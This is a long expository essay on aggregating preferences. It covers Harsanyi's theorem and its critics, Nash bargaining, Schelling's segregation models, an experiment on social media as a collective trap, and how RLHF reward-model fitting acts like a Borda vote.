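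Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people compare the utilities of different people all the time. For example, if he can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert, he will ask which of his friends would enjoy it most. He theorizes that we can do this because people's utilities differ due to their upbringing, genes and experience, and the same psychological laws connect these causes to utility in everyone. We know little about those laws, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially for people from very different cultures, but they can still be meaningful. He admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

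In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparing people's utility, partly by using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, under such methods, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.

Another approach starts from the judge's decisions. In an online comment, Nebel describes the philosopher John Broome's idea that we can use the theorem itself to compare people. Deciding that a benefit to the Webers counts for more than some benefit to the Kellers is itself a comparison of the two. This is coherent, but the comparison then can't be evidence that the decision was right, because a judge who favors the Kellers for bad reasons will also end up with a set of weights.

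To add up utilities, the judge only has to know whether the Webers gain more from a change than the Kellers lose, not which family is better off overall. The philosopher John Rawls's rule of favoring whoever is worst off, if "worst off" means having the lowest utility, requires the judge to know which family is worse off, but not how one family's gain compares in size with the other's loss.

### A coin toss or a certain winner

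A judge who adds up utilities can never think that drawing lots between the pasture rules is better than simply adopting the best one.

Suppose the pasture has room for one more cow, and the place is worth 1 unit to whichever family gets it. The judge weighs the families equally. The total is 1 whether he gives the place to the Kellers or tosses a coin for it, so he must be indifferent between the two. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives both families a fair chance. He concluded that expected utility theory is the wrong standard for an impartial judge, though it may suit individuals. Machina's example, which Mongin and Pivato also discuss, appeals to the same intuition. A mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than just hand it to one of them.

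Harsanyi replied that a judge should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that chance had already decided who was born a Keller and who a Weber before the village had a place to give away. An observer who didn't know which he would be would have an even chance of getting the place under either plan. This seems a weak reply, because it would equally excuse a village that favored the Kellers every year.

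A more promising reply is to count unfair treatment as part of the outcome. The Webers are then worse off if the judge passes them over than if they lose a toss, so the toss has the higher total. This saves the theorem, but the judge has to decide how bad unfairness is. If judges may redescribe outcomes however they like, it is also hard to say what choice would violate the axioms.

Diamond's intuition also has a difficulty, because fair chances can conflict with equal results. Mongin and Pivato report an example in which one plan gives A 3 units of utility and B 1 unit for certain, while another gives the winner of a coin toss 4 units and the loser none. The toss gives each person an expected 2 units, but the loser ends up with less than B would get under the first plan. The total is always 4, so a judge who adds up utilities ranks the plans equally.

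### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but doubted that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but Harsanyi's numbers come from choices between lotteries, and those choices may depend partly on how a person feels about risk.

For example, suppose the table measures wellbeing correctly, but the Webers are cautious about risk. They would give up the winter limit only for at least a 50 percent chance of equal shares, instead of 25 percent. Their lottery utility for the winter limit is therefore 50, even though it makes them no better off than before. With equal weights, the winter limit now wins by 150 to 140, although total wellbeing is still higher under equal shares, by 140 to 125. Because of their caution, the Webers end up with the rule they like least of the three.

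If utility grows more slowly than wellbeing, as it does for the cautious Webers, then adding utilities also favors people who have less. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take utility to be the square root of wellbeing. Total utility is then about 4.5 if two people have 5 units of wellbeing each, but only about 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has nothing, even though total wellbeing is the same. Giving this kind of priority to the worse off is called prioritarianism, and Harsanyi's theorem is as compatible with it as with utilitarianism.

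One reply is that utility and wellbeing do match, because a gamble is good for a person exactly when it raises her expected wellbeing. But then a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling her wellbeing and a 49 percent chance of losing all of it would be good for her, which most people would find hard to accept.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the critics assume too much, because their objection requires wellbeing to have a definite scale of its own, from which lottery utilities could differ. She thinks the word had no such precise meaning before the 1940s. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her analogy about moving boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If wellbeing is like this, Harsanyi was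 entitled to use lotteries to define its scale.

Mongin and Pivato agree with critics that the axioms alone don't make lottery utilities a measure of welfare or of strength of preference. Some critics conclude that these utilities can't be such a measure, but Mongin and Pivato argue that this doesn't follow, since further assumptions could connect the two. That seems right, but it means the case for adding depends on those assumptions as well as on Harsanyi's theorem. The objection still applies if the aim is only to satisfy wants, since how badly a person wants something may also differ from how much she would gamble for it.

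### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Everyone knows the odds in Harsanyi's lotteries, but people often disagree about the odds in real decisions. When they do, even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to which option is better.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. In their example, two men want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. In slides by Billot, which give numbers that fit the example, winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and not fighting 0. A man who gives himself an 85 percent chance expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer it. But whoever wins, the total will be 1 − 5 = −4, so a judge can be certain that the duel lowers the total without knowing how skilled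 either man is.

Mongin (2016, written in 1997) calls this *spurious unanimity*. The men disagree about what would be a good result and about what is likely to happen, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin had already proved that the problem is general. Suppose two people and the judge all follow expected utility theory, each with their own probabilities, and the two people have different utilities but agree about at least one choice. Then the judge can respect all of the two people's unanimous preferences only if those two people hold identical beliefs.

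Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler solve this by respecting unanimity only when the choice depends on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. This excludes the duel. With this restriction, the judge again ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, and the judge's beliefs are a weighted average of everyone else's.

People can agree on probabilities and still be misled, as in this version of an example from Mongin and Pivato. A lost cow has a 49 percent chance of being in the west valley, a 49 percent chance of being in the east valley, and a 2 percent chance of being on the ridge between them. Anna learns that it isn't in the east valley, and Bruno learns that it isn't in the west valley. Each is now 96 percent sure that it is in one of the valleys, so both vote to search the valleys rather than the ridge. If they had shared what they learned, they would have known that the cow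 was on the ridge. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes this as a second kind of spurious unanimity, in which people agree only because each knows something that the others don't.

The same worry applies to some markets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish trade based on different tastes from trade based on incompatible beliefs. When a baker swaps bread for shoes, neither side's tastes can be wrong, but when two investors bet against each other because each is sure the other is mistaken, at least one of them is probably wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose counting a trade as an improvement only if everyone wants it and would still want it under some single set of beliefs. No single set of beliefs would make both men want the duel, because they can't both have a better than 83 percent chance of winning.

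### A machine that serves two people

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who want to build a machine to act for both of them, such as two nations with a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. Critch shows that if the parties' beliefs differ, both can expect to do better under another arrangement than they would by agreeing on weights and having the machine maximize the weighted sum of their utilities.

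In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice everything when the cake looks red and Bob everything when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't do this. It will halve the cake or give it all to the same person whatever the color, unless the weights produce a tie, and even then at least one of them expects less than 27.

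A policy is efficient here if no other policy is better for both parties, with each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that any such policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while halving it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. After three such observations the ratio would be 729 to 1, and Bob's wants would hardly affect the machine's choices. If the two have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

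Alice and Bob's bet resembles the duel. Whatever color the cake appears to be, one of them gets 30 and the other nothing, so the total is certain to be 30 instead of 40. Bob may also lose his influence only because he was wrong about sensors, which has nothing to do with how much he likes cake. Critch cares about what both parties expect because they may build rival machines if a shared one isn't attractive to both in advance, and between nations this could mean an arms race. His proof assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob had seen the sensor's test results, Alice would do better to ask him about them than to bet.

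### Bargaining instead of adding

Efficiency alone doesn't settle what the machine should do, because a policy that serves only Alice is efficient too. Critch notes that each party will also compare any deal with what they could get without one. This comparison is central to the main alternative to adding up preferences, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash argued that two rational people would agree to the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed.

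If the Kellers and the Webers can't agree, the pasture is ruined and both get 0. The product of their utilities is 100 × 25 = 2,500 under the winter limit and 40 × 100 = 4,000 under equal shares. A lottery with a one in three chance of the winter limit and a two in three chance of equal shares gives the Kellers an expected utility of 60 and the Webers 75. The product is then 4,500, the highest any lottery can give. A judge who adds utilities with equal weights would choose equal shares outright.

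Nash derived the product from four conditions. The agreement must be efficient. It must treat the two sides alike if their situations are alike. It must not depend on the units in which anyone's utility happens to be expressed. And removing options that nobody would have chosen must not change it. (This resembles Arrow's independence condition but is a different requirement.)

The village example shows how these conditions work together. If we measure the Kellers' utility in units of 60 and the Webers' in units of 75, the two numbers add up to 2 for every lottery between the winter limit and equal shares. If the families could also reach every other way of splitting 2 units, their situations would be identical, and they would settle on 1 each. Removing those extra options doesn't change the outcome, because the families didn't choose any of them. In the original units, 1 each is 60 for the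 Kellers and 75 for the Webers.

Nash's solution avoids comparing people. If the Kellers' numbers are doubled, every product doubles and the same lottery still has the largest one. But the result depends on what each family would have without an agreement. Suppose the Kellers own a private pasture and would still have 40 if talks failed. The lottery that maximizes the product now gives the winter limit a two in three chance. The Kellers expect 80 and the Webers only 50, although neither family's view of the three rules has changed.

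This plausibly predicts what people will sign, but it is a less attractive standard of what is best for them together, because a family gets less when it has nothing to fall back on. The private pasture doesn't change the sum with fixed weights, but someone has to defend the weights. Critch adds that parties may exaggerate their alternatives to get a better deal.

### Ranking outcomes and reaching them

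Suppose both families accept the equal weights, so that equal shares are best with a total of 140 and ruin is worst with 0. If the village never adopts a rule, each family still gains by sending up another cow, and the pasture is ruined. Harsanyi's premises concern how a judge should rank outcomes, so they don't give the Kellers a reason to keep a cow at home unless the Kellers care about the total. If the sum is justified, it can be used to measure how much the families lose, just as the price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the best total.

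Market trade can maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the weights depend on what each person owned at the start. Under the conditions of the first welfare theorem, trade leads to an efficient outcome, and with tastes like those of the two hermits, an efficient outcome maximizes some such sum. On the island where Ada began with three figs, Ben was 119 times as rich as she was. If both hermits' utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a person's brandy and figs adds the same amount, their trade maximizes a sum in which Ben's utility counts 119 times as much as Ada's. A judge who weighed them equally would have given each of them 60 glasses and 120 figs.

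## What segregation models and social media experiments show

We know what the hermits, prisoners and drivers in the earlier examples want because their preferences are part of each example. Real people's preferences are harder to determine, because a choice shows only which option someone prefers if everyone else's behavior stays the same. The economist Thomas Schelling faced this difficulty when he studied American cities. Most neighborhoods were nearly all white or nearly all Black, but that did not by itself show that their residents wanted them that way.

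In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling argued that segregation doesn't prove that people want to live apart. He gave imaginary people mild preferences about their neighbors, let them move, and observed what pattern emerged.

### A table of wedding guests

In a small version of his simplest model, eight wedding guests sit in a circle, four from the bride's family (B) and four from the groom's (G), in alternating seats. A guest is content if at least one of the two people next to her belongs to her own family. Taking turns clockwise, each guest who isn't content moves to the nearest spot between two other guests where she would be content. If two spots are equally near, she takes the clockwise one.

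| | Seating (the last guest sits next to the first) |
|---|---|
| **Start** | B G B G B G B G |
| **After one move** | G B B G B G B G |
| **After two moves** | G B B B G G B G |
| **After three moves** | G B B B B G G G |

The first B moves past one G to sit next to another B. This also brings two Gs together, so both Gs are content. Two moves later, the families occupy opposite halves of the table and nobody wants to move. Each guest wanted half of her neighbors to be family, but on average three quarters are. Seating everyone in pairs, B B G G B B G G, would also have made them all content, with exactly half of each guest's neighbors from her own family.

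Schelling's own run used a line of 70 people, half stars and half zeros, in random order. Each wanted at least four of his eight nearest neighbors to be like him. The line began 0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 +. The star in second place had mostly zeros near him, so he moved past six people to the nearest place where four of his eight neighbors were stars. At the start, 26 people were discontented. Others' moves made eight more discontented, but after a second round everyone was content. The line then consisted of six blocks, alternately stars and zeros, of 6 to 16 people each, and about 81 percent of neighbors were alike.

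Nobody in the line chose this pattern, but nobody objects to it, because these people care only about having enough neighbors like themselves and don't mind having more. The pattern is therefore not a collective trap. It would be one if they also liked some variety, since 30 of the 70 ended up with no neighbor of the other kind.

### Mild demands and strong results

Schelling also placed 138 pieces of two colors at random on a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving about a third of the squares empty. The pieces stood for people who wanted at least half of their neighbors, on the eight surrounding squares, to be their own color. He moved each piece that fell short of this to the nearest empty square that met it. At the start, 43 pieces fell short. When the moves ended, an average of 80 to 83 percent of a piece's neighbors were its own color. When he moved the pieces in a different order from the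 same starting layout, the figure was about 90 percent.

The result depended heavily on how much people demanded:

| What each piece wanted | Neighbors of the same color, for each neighbor of the other |
|---|---|
| About a third of its neighbors alike | Fewer than 1.5 |
| Half of its neighbors alike | More than 4 |
| Three like neighbors in the eight squares around it, with no view about the rest | About 3 |

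Segregation rises quickly between the first row and the second, partly because more people are unhappy at the start when they demand more neighbors of their own color. Each person who moves goes somewhere with more of his own color and raises that color's share there. He also leaves his old neighbors of that color with one fewer neighbor like them, which may make some of them move too.

In the third row, the pieces represent people who don't object to the other color and only want some neighbors of their own, as a few immigrants in a new city might. Yet 38 percent of the pieces ended up with no neighbor of the other color. Someone who saw only the finished board would probably guess that the two groups disliked each other.

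### A neighborhood that tips

In another of Schelling's models, people care about the racial mix of a whole neighborhood with fixed boundaries. Everyone wants to live there as long as the other group isn't too numerous. Suppose 100 white families and 50 Black families are interested. In each group, the most tolerant family accepts two families of the other group for every one of its own, the least tolerant accepts none, and the rest are spread evenly in between.

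If the 25 most tolerant families of each color live in the neighborhood, all 50 are content. But other white families would be content there too, so a 26th moves in. The least tolerant Black family there accepts only one white family for each Black one, so it leaves. The least tolerant of the remaining 24 Black families accepts up to 1.04 white families for each Black one but now faces 1.08, so it leaves too. With 26 white families present, no number of Black families would be content to stay, and eventually all 25 leave. The rest of the white families then move in.

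This outcome isn't a collective trap either, because 25 Black families have lost a neighborhood they liked but 75 white families have gained it. Whether that is worse overall depends on how one weighs the losses against the gains, and the families' moves don't settle that. Schelling found that limits on numbers can preserve a mixture. In this example, the original mix would last if at most 25 families of each color could live there, because nobody inside wants to leave and nobody else could move in.

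### When everyone wants a mixed neighborhood

So far nobody in the model has actively wanted integration. Schelling also tried adding an upper limit, so that someone with eight neighbors wanted three to six neighbors like himself. Mixed patterns then appeared, but they took many more moves to reach, and Schelling warned that some people might never find a place that suited them.

Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, went further and assumed that everybody's favorite neighborhood is exactly half and half. The wedding table shows how segregation can still follow. Suppose each guest would most like one neighbor from each family, and the guests are sitting in pairs:

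B B G G B B G G

Everyone has what they want most. In Pancs and Vriend's model, people take turns to choose a place at random from those they like best, even if they are already in one. So one B from the second pair may move next to the first pair:

B B B G G B G G

She still has one neighbor from each family, but the B she left behind now sits between two Gs. He moves next to the other Bs:

B B B B G G G G

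Now only the four guests where the families meet have one neighbor from each family. Any other guest will move to one of those places when she gets the chance, but this pushes somebody else into the middle, and the two halves never break up.

Pancs and Vriend proved that the same thing happens on a ring of any size, as long as the two types are equal in number and each type's population is large compared with a neighborhood. They also ran a simulation 1,000 times with 20 people on a ring, each with eight neighbors. Eighteen arrangements would have given all 20 people their ideal neighborhood, but every run ended with two solid blocks, which gave it to only four.

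This outcome is much worse, by the group's own preferences, than anything in Schelling's threshold models. Everyone likes the mixed arrangements at least as much as the blocks, and most people like them more. But the blocks are not strictly a collective trap as defined earlier, because they are not an equilibrium. People in the middle of a block can always do better by moving, and they keep moving without improving the overall pattern. The result also depends on contented people moving when they have nothing to gain. If they stayed where they were, the pairs at the wedding table would last all evening.

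On a board with empty squares, the outcome depends on what people want when they can't have an even mix. Pancs and Vriend ran 1,000 simulations for each kind of preference, with ten people of each type on a board of 25 squares. They counted the clusters at the end of each run, where two clusters mean complete segregation.

| Preference | Average number of clusters | Neighbors alike |
|---|---|---|
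| **Random placement, for comparison** | 7.8 | 47% |
| **Equally happy with any share of like neighbors from half upward** | 2.1 | 80% |
| **Most wants half, and would rather be in the majority than the minority** | 2.0 | 73% |
| **Most wants half, and minds either imbalance equally** | 5.0 | 50% |

The third row is probably the most important. These people like integration best, but they would rather live mostly among their own group than be outnumbered. When no evenly mixed square is free, a person choosing between a square with 70 percent like neighbors and one with 70 percent unlike neighbors takes the first. That choice makes the remaining squares less mixed for whoever moves next. Without this preference for being in the majority, segregation on the board is fairly mild.

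Pancs and Vriend conclude that, in their ring model, teaching people to value mixed neighborhoods does not produce such neighborhoods and makes people unhappier with the segregated ones they have. They also say that simply rewarding moves that increase integration, or taxing those that reduce it, would not work.

The economist Junfu Zhang reached a similar result in *Residential Segregation in an All-Integrationist World* (2004), which models moving house as a game between neighbors on a grid. In the model, segregation emerges and persists even though everyone would most like a neighborhood that is half Black and half white.

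In *Competition between Collective and Individual Dynamics*, Grauwin and colleagues (2009) modeled a city and varied how much weight residents give to the effect of their moves on others. The city becomes segregated and total satisfaction is low when residents consider only themselves, but it becomes mixed and total satisfaction is high when they give enough weight to others. Their tastes about neighborhoods are the same in both cases, so the loss comes from the externality, meaning the effect on others that movers ignore, as it does when drivers crowd a narrow road.

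### Whether the models explain real cities

These models show that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city, but not that such preferences segregated Chicago or Detroit. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination, whether legal or illegal, and the separation of rich from poor. He thought his own subject might rank only third, after these two, but that in a matter as important as racial segregation even third place deserved attention.

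Many historians would rank deliberate discrimination well ahead of individual preference as a cause of segregation. Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017) argues that American governments deliberately created much of the country's segregation, through measures such as public housing policy and federal mortgage rules. Black families who couldn't get mortgages for houses in white suburbs were kept out by such rules, not by their own mild preferences.

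The explanations can be combined. Schelling suggested that economic differences might produce some segregation at first, that this could make people more conscious of color, and that their own choices might then increase the segregation. Removing the economic differences might not undo it. Government discrimination could start the same process. Schelling and his critics would then both be partly right, but it would be very hard to measure how much each cause contributed.

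Two studies of tipping both used census data on American neighborhoods from 1970 to 2000 but reached different conclusions. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, found that in most cities white residents moved out much faster once the minority share passed a threshold of between 5 and 20 percent, depending on the city. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, found that more white residents left neighborhoods that began with a high white share than left mixed ones, and concluded that the tipping model largely fails.

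The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a neighborhood that is 90 percent white could already be past a threshold of 10 percent. But a threshold that low doesn't fit the assumption that everyone is happy with an even mix. Perhaps white residents were much less tolerant than the people in Schelling's model, or perhaps they left early because they expected others to leave. Census figures can't distinguish these explanations. Schelling warned against inferring motives from overall patterns, and that warning also applies to citing a segregated city as evidence for his model.

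Traffic is an easier case, because nearly every driver wants a shorter trip. *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2008) simulated drivers on the road networks of Boston, New York and London. Drivers who each chose their own fastest route spent up to about 30 percent more time on the road than under the best assignment of routes, depending on the amount of traffic. The simulations also identified streets whose closure would have improved traffic, as in Braess's example. Because the drivers were simulated, the study shows how much time selfish route choices could waste on these roads, not how much drivers actually lost.

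### The price of quitting alone and the price of quitting together

It is harder to tell what people want from social media. A student who spends two hours a day on TikTok apparently values it, but she might wish it didn't exist. She may be using it only because everyone she knows is.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured these two things separately for TikTok and Instagram. They count a user as trapped if she prefers to use the platform while others do, but would rather nobody used it. Suppose she would pay $10 to live on a campus without TikTok, but being the only one without it would be $50 worse for her than living on that campus. She will keep using TikTok unless someone pays her at least $40. An economist who knew only about the $40 would conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

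More than 1,000 American college students took part in the summer of 2023. A 2024 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* describes the design in detail. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, along with 336 students who didn't use TikTok and only 25 who didn't use Instagram. Users of each platform went through three steps:

1. Each student considered a series of offers of up to $200 to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researchers said that a computer would draw the actual payment at random, and that a selected student would get it only if her answers showed that she would accept that amount. Naming a higher price therefore couldn't increase her payment and might lose her an offer she would have liked.
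2. She considered similar offers for a case in which the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate in return for money. They told her to expect about 90 percent of students to comply.
3. She chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including her own. If she preferred the shutdown, the researchers offered her a random amount of money to give it up. They raised the offer when she turned it down and lowered it when she accepted, until they had narrowed down how much the shutdown was worth to her. If she preferred to keep things as they were, they asked how much she would need to be paid to accept the shutdown.

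The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these results:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Average payment users need to quit alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Average payment users need once others have been asked to quit** | $39 | $37 |
| **Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit** | $24 | $6 |
| **Users who would pay something for everyone to quit** | 60% | 46% |
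| **Average amount that users and nonusers together would pay** | $43 | $9 |

By the usual measure, which assumes other students keep using TikTok, the app is worth $55 a month to the average user. Compared with a campus where nobody has it, it is worth minus $24. If both averages are right, the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody has it. Nonusers are already in roughly the position of that lone student, and 83 percent of those in the TikTok study would pay for a shutdown.

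The evidence for Instagram is weaker. Fewer than half of its users would pay to get rid of it, and the median user would need about $10 to accept a shutdown. A large minority of users seem to be trapped.

Users who would rather live without a platform most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. Among these users, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave this reason. One wrote that without the platform "I will be completely out of the loop".

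A third of the TikTok group also mentioned addiction. A student who can't stop scrolling has a problem even if nobody else uses the app, so addiction alone doesn't create a collective trap. It also doesn't easily explain the gap between the first step and the third, because her habit would be equally hard to break in both, unless quitting is much easier when others quit too.

The second row of the table shows that the average user still wants $39 to give up TikTok even when most other participants are expected to quit. If students only wanted to be wherever their friends were, like the two friends who both ended up eating pizza, they could agree to leave. But these students would be tempted to go back after everyone else had left, so Bursztyn and colleagues compare their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to quit would need enforcement, something like the counts and fines that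 kept cows off the pasture at Törbel.

Firms can also profit from such a trap. A company usually wins customers by making its product better, but it can also win them by making life worse for people without the product. Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok hiding comments from people without accounts and Apple showing messages from other phones in green bubbles. The pursuit of profit leads Smith's merchant to produce what people value, but in these cases it can lead a firm to produce something many of its own customers would pay to get rid of.

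### How far to trust the experiment

The students are not typical of social media users. All were between 18 and 30, and about two thirds were women. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part once they learned that they would have to share their account names. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that these refusals severely limit what they can say about the average student. Those who refused probably value the platforms more, although 39 percent of those who refused in the Instagram study still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who took part.

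Students also may not have believed that the shutdown would happen. The researchers promised to carry out one of the two campus-wide plans only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university. The survey company's panel included about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges in the study, and no shutdown took place. A student who thought the shutdown was hypothetical could say she would give up money without expecting to lose any.

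Students in the Instagram study put the chance of recruiting enough people at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for a shutdown. This only partly answers the objection. The researchers write that their approach may come close to deception, and suggest that future studies could make the offer more credible by working with small groups.

The shutdown would also last only four weeks, and someone might pay for a month's break with all her friends but still not want the app abolished. The study also asked users, with no money at stake, whether they would prefer a world without the app. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would, although 60 percent would pay for the four-week shutdown. It is a bit puzzling that the order was reversed for Instagram, with 57 percent preferring a world without it and 46 percent willing to pay for the shutdown.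 Individual students' answers to the two kinds of question are strongly correlated, so neither set of answers is just noise, but the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

Other objections have better answers:

- The first step couldn't record a negative price, while the third could record prices down to minus $200, which might have created the gap by itself. But only 8 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users needed no payment to quit alone. Even if each of them would really have paid $210 to quit, the averages would still be $38 and $19 in the platforms' favor.
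- Students might simply dislike big technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. The researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps, who on average wanted to be paid to accept a shutdown. Only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without the apps.
- Students might have been paying to help their classmates. The researchers tried to rule this out by promising every other participant just enough money to make up for losing the account, so that there would be nobody to help.

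Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, as they disclose in the brief. This gives them an interest in concluding that people want such breaks, so a replication by a different team would be especially useful.

The experiment is good evidence that many students are in a trap of this kind, but weaker evidence about how many or how badly off they are. It is enough to refute the argument that a popular product must make its users better off because they choose it. It doesn't show that social media does more harm than good to people in general, and Bursztyn and colleagues don't recommend a ban for adults, partly because many students in their sample want the platforms to exist.

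### Finding out how common traps are

The experiment tested two platforms that critics already suspected and one kind of app that they didn't. This is a sensible way to find out whether traps exist, but it can't show what share of products are traps. Estimating that share would require choosing products and habits more or less at random and asking people the same two questions about each: how much they would need to be paid to give it up alone, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues report that many people say they would prefer a world without luxury goods, and one in which companies released new versions of products less often, but these were survey answers with no money involved.

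Researchers need to make a similar comparison for housing by asking families which mix of neighbors they prefer, and whether they would choose a mixed neighborhood if they were sure it would stay mixed. If many say yes but few such neighborhoods last, that would suggest a problem like the one in Pancs and Vriend's model. If most say no, segregation may be closer to what they want. Researchers would learn little from either answer about families who can't afford to move or whom landlords turn away.

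Actual shutdowns would provide better evidence than promised ones, and governments have started to impose some. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools, and Australia had banned social media accounts for children under 16. These rules cover younger people than the experiment did, and a school phone ban differs from a social media ban. But researchers could ask the affected students whether they want an exemption for themselves and whether they want the rule repealed for everyone. If students are in a trap, many should want the exemption but not the repeal, whereas if they simply like their phones, they should want both.

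## What an AI learns from the pooled judgements of many people

Developers of AI chatbots also infer what people want from their choices, and they use the choices of many people to train a single model. Nobody can write down a complete description of a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns such comparisons into training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version, which has three steps:

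1. The language model writes several answers to a question. A human judge sees two of them and picks the one she prefers.
2. A reward model learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, and the developer adjusts it until the scores fit the judges' choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

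The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a judge prefers y to another answer z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins about 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95 percent. In the third step, ideal training would multiply each answer's probability by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a lighter penalty for drifting.

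The formula gives each answer only one score, so it treats disagreement between judges as random error. That is reasonable if the question has a right answer and judges sometimes miss it. But suppose half the judges want a chatbot to be blunt about a bad diagnosis and the other half want it to be gentle. Neither half has made an error, and giving each answer a single score means settling their disagreement in some way.

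### Fitting the scores is a vote

Suppose 100 judges rank three answers to the same question. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. In a majority vote between each pair, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. All 100 judges prefer B to C.

If the developer has unlimited comparisons, every pair comes up equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score, then the scores will rank the answers by the Borda rule, which the village used to elect its cow counter. An answer's Borda score here is the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the answers on the list. The average includes the answer's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie, or one half.

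| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.52 |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although most judges prefer A to B. According to the fitted scores, 63 percent of judges would choose B over A, but only 45 percent do.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this always happens. If the scores predict too few wins for B on average, raising B's score improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering it does. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average must equal its actual average:

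Borda(y) = the average over all z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

For B, the predictions are 0.50 against itself, 0.63 against A and 0.82 against C, which average 0.65, as they should. The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it increases with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore also have a higher r. (The equation goes back at least to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.)

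If the developer drops C from the list, A beats B by 0.525 to 0.475. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the list includes C, which nobody ranks first. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence.

B is a defensible choice. Every judge ranks it first or second, while 45 judges rank A last. If each step up a ranking is worth the same to everyone, B also has the highest total utility. But critics of the Borda rule object that it favors bland compromises over answers that some people love and others hate.

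B leads A by only 0.53 points, but training can exaggerate that lead. If the two answers were equally likely before training, a β of 1 makes B 1.7 times as likely as A, and a β of 10 makes it 200 times as likely. A chatbot trained with a β of 10 would hardly ever give A, the answer that most judges preferred. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's answers *preference collapse*.

A small change in how developers handle the data can also reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the judges' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. A 55–45 split then counts the same as 100–0, and the scores rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A ranks first. This step replaces one voting rule with another, though an engineer could easily mistake it for cleaning up noisy data.

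### Near-copies of the same answer

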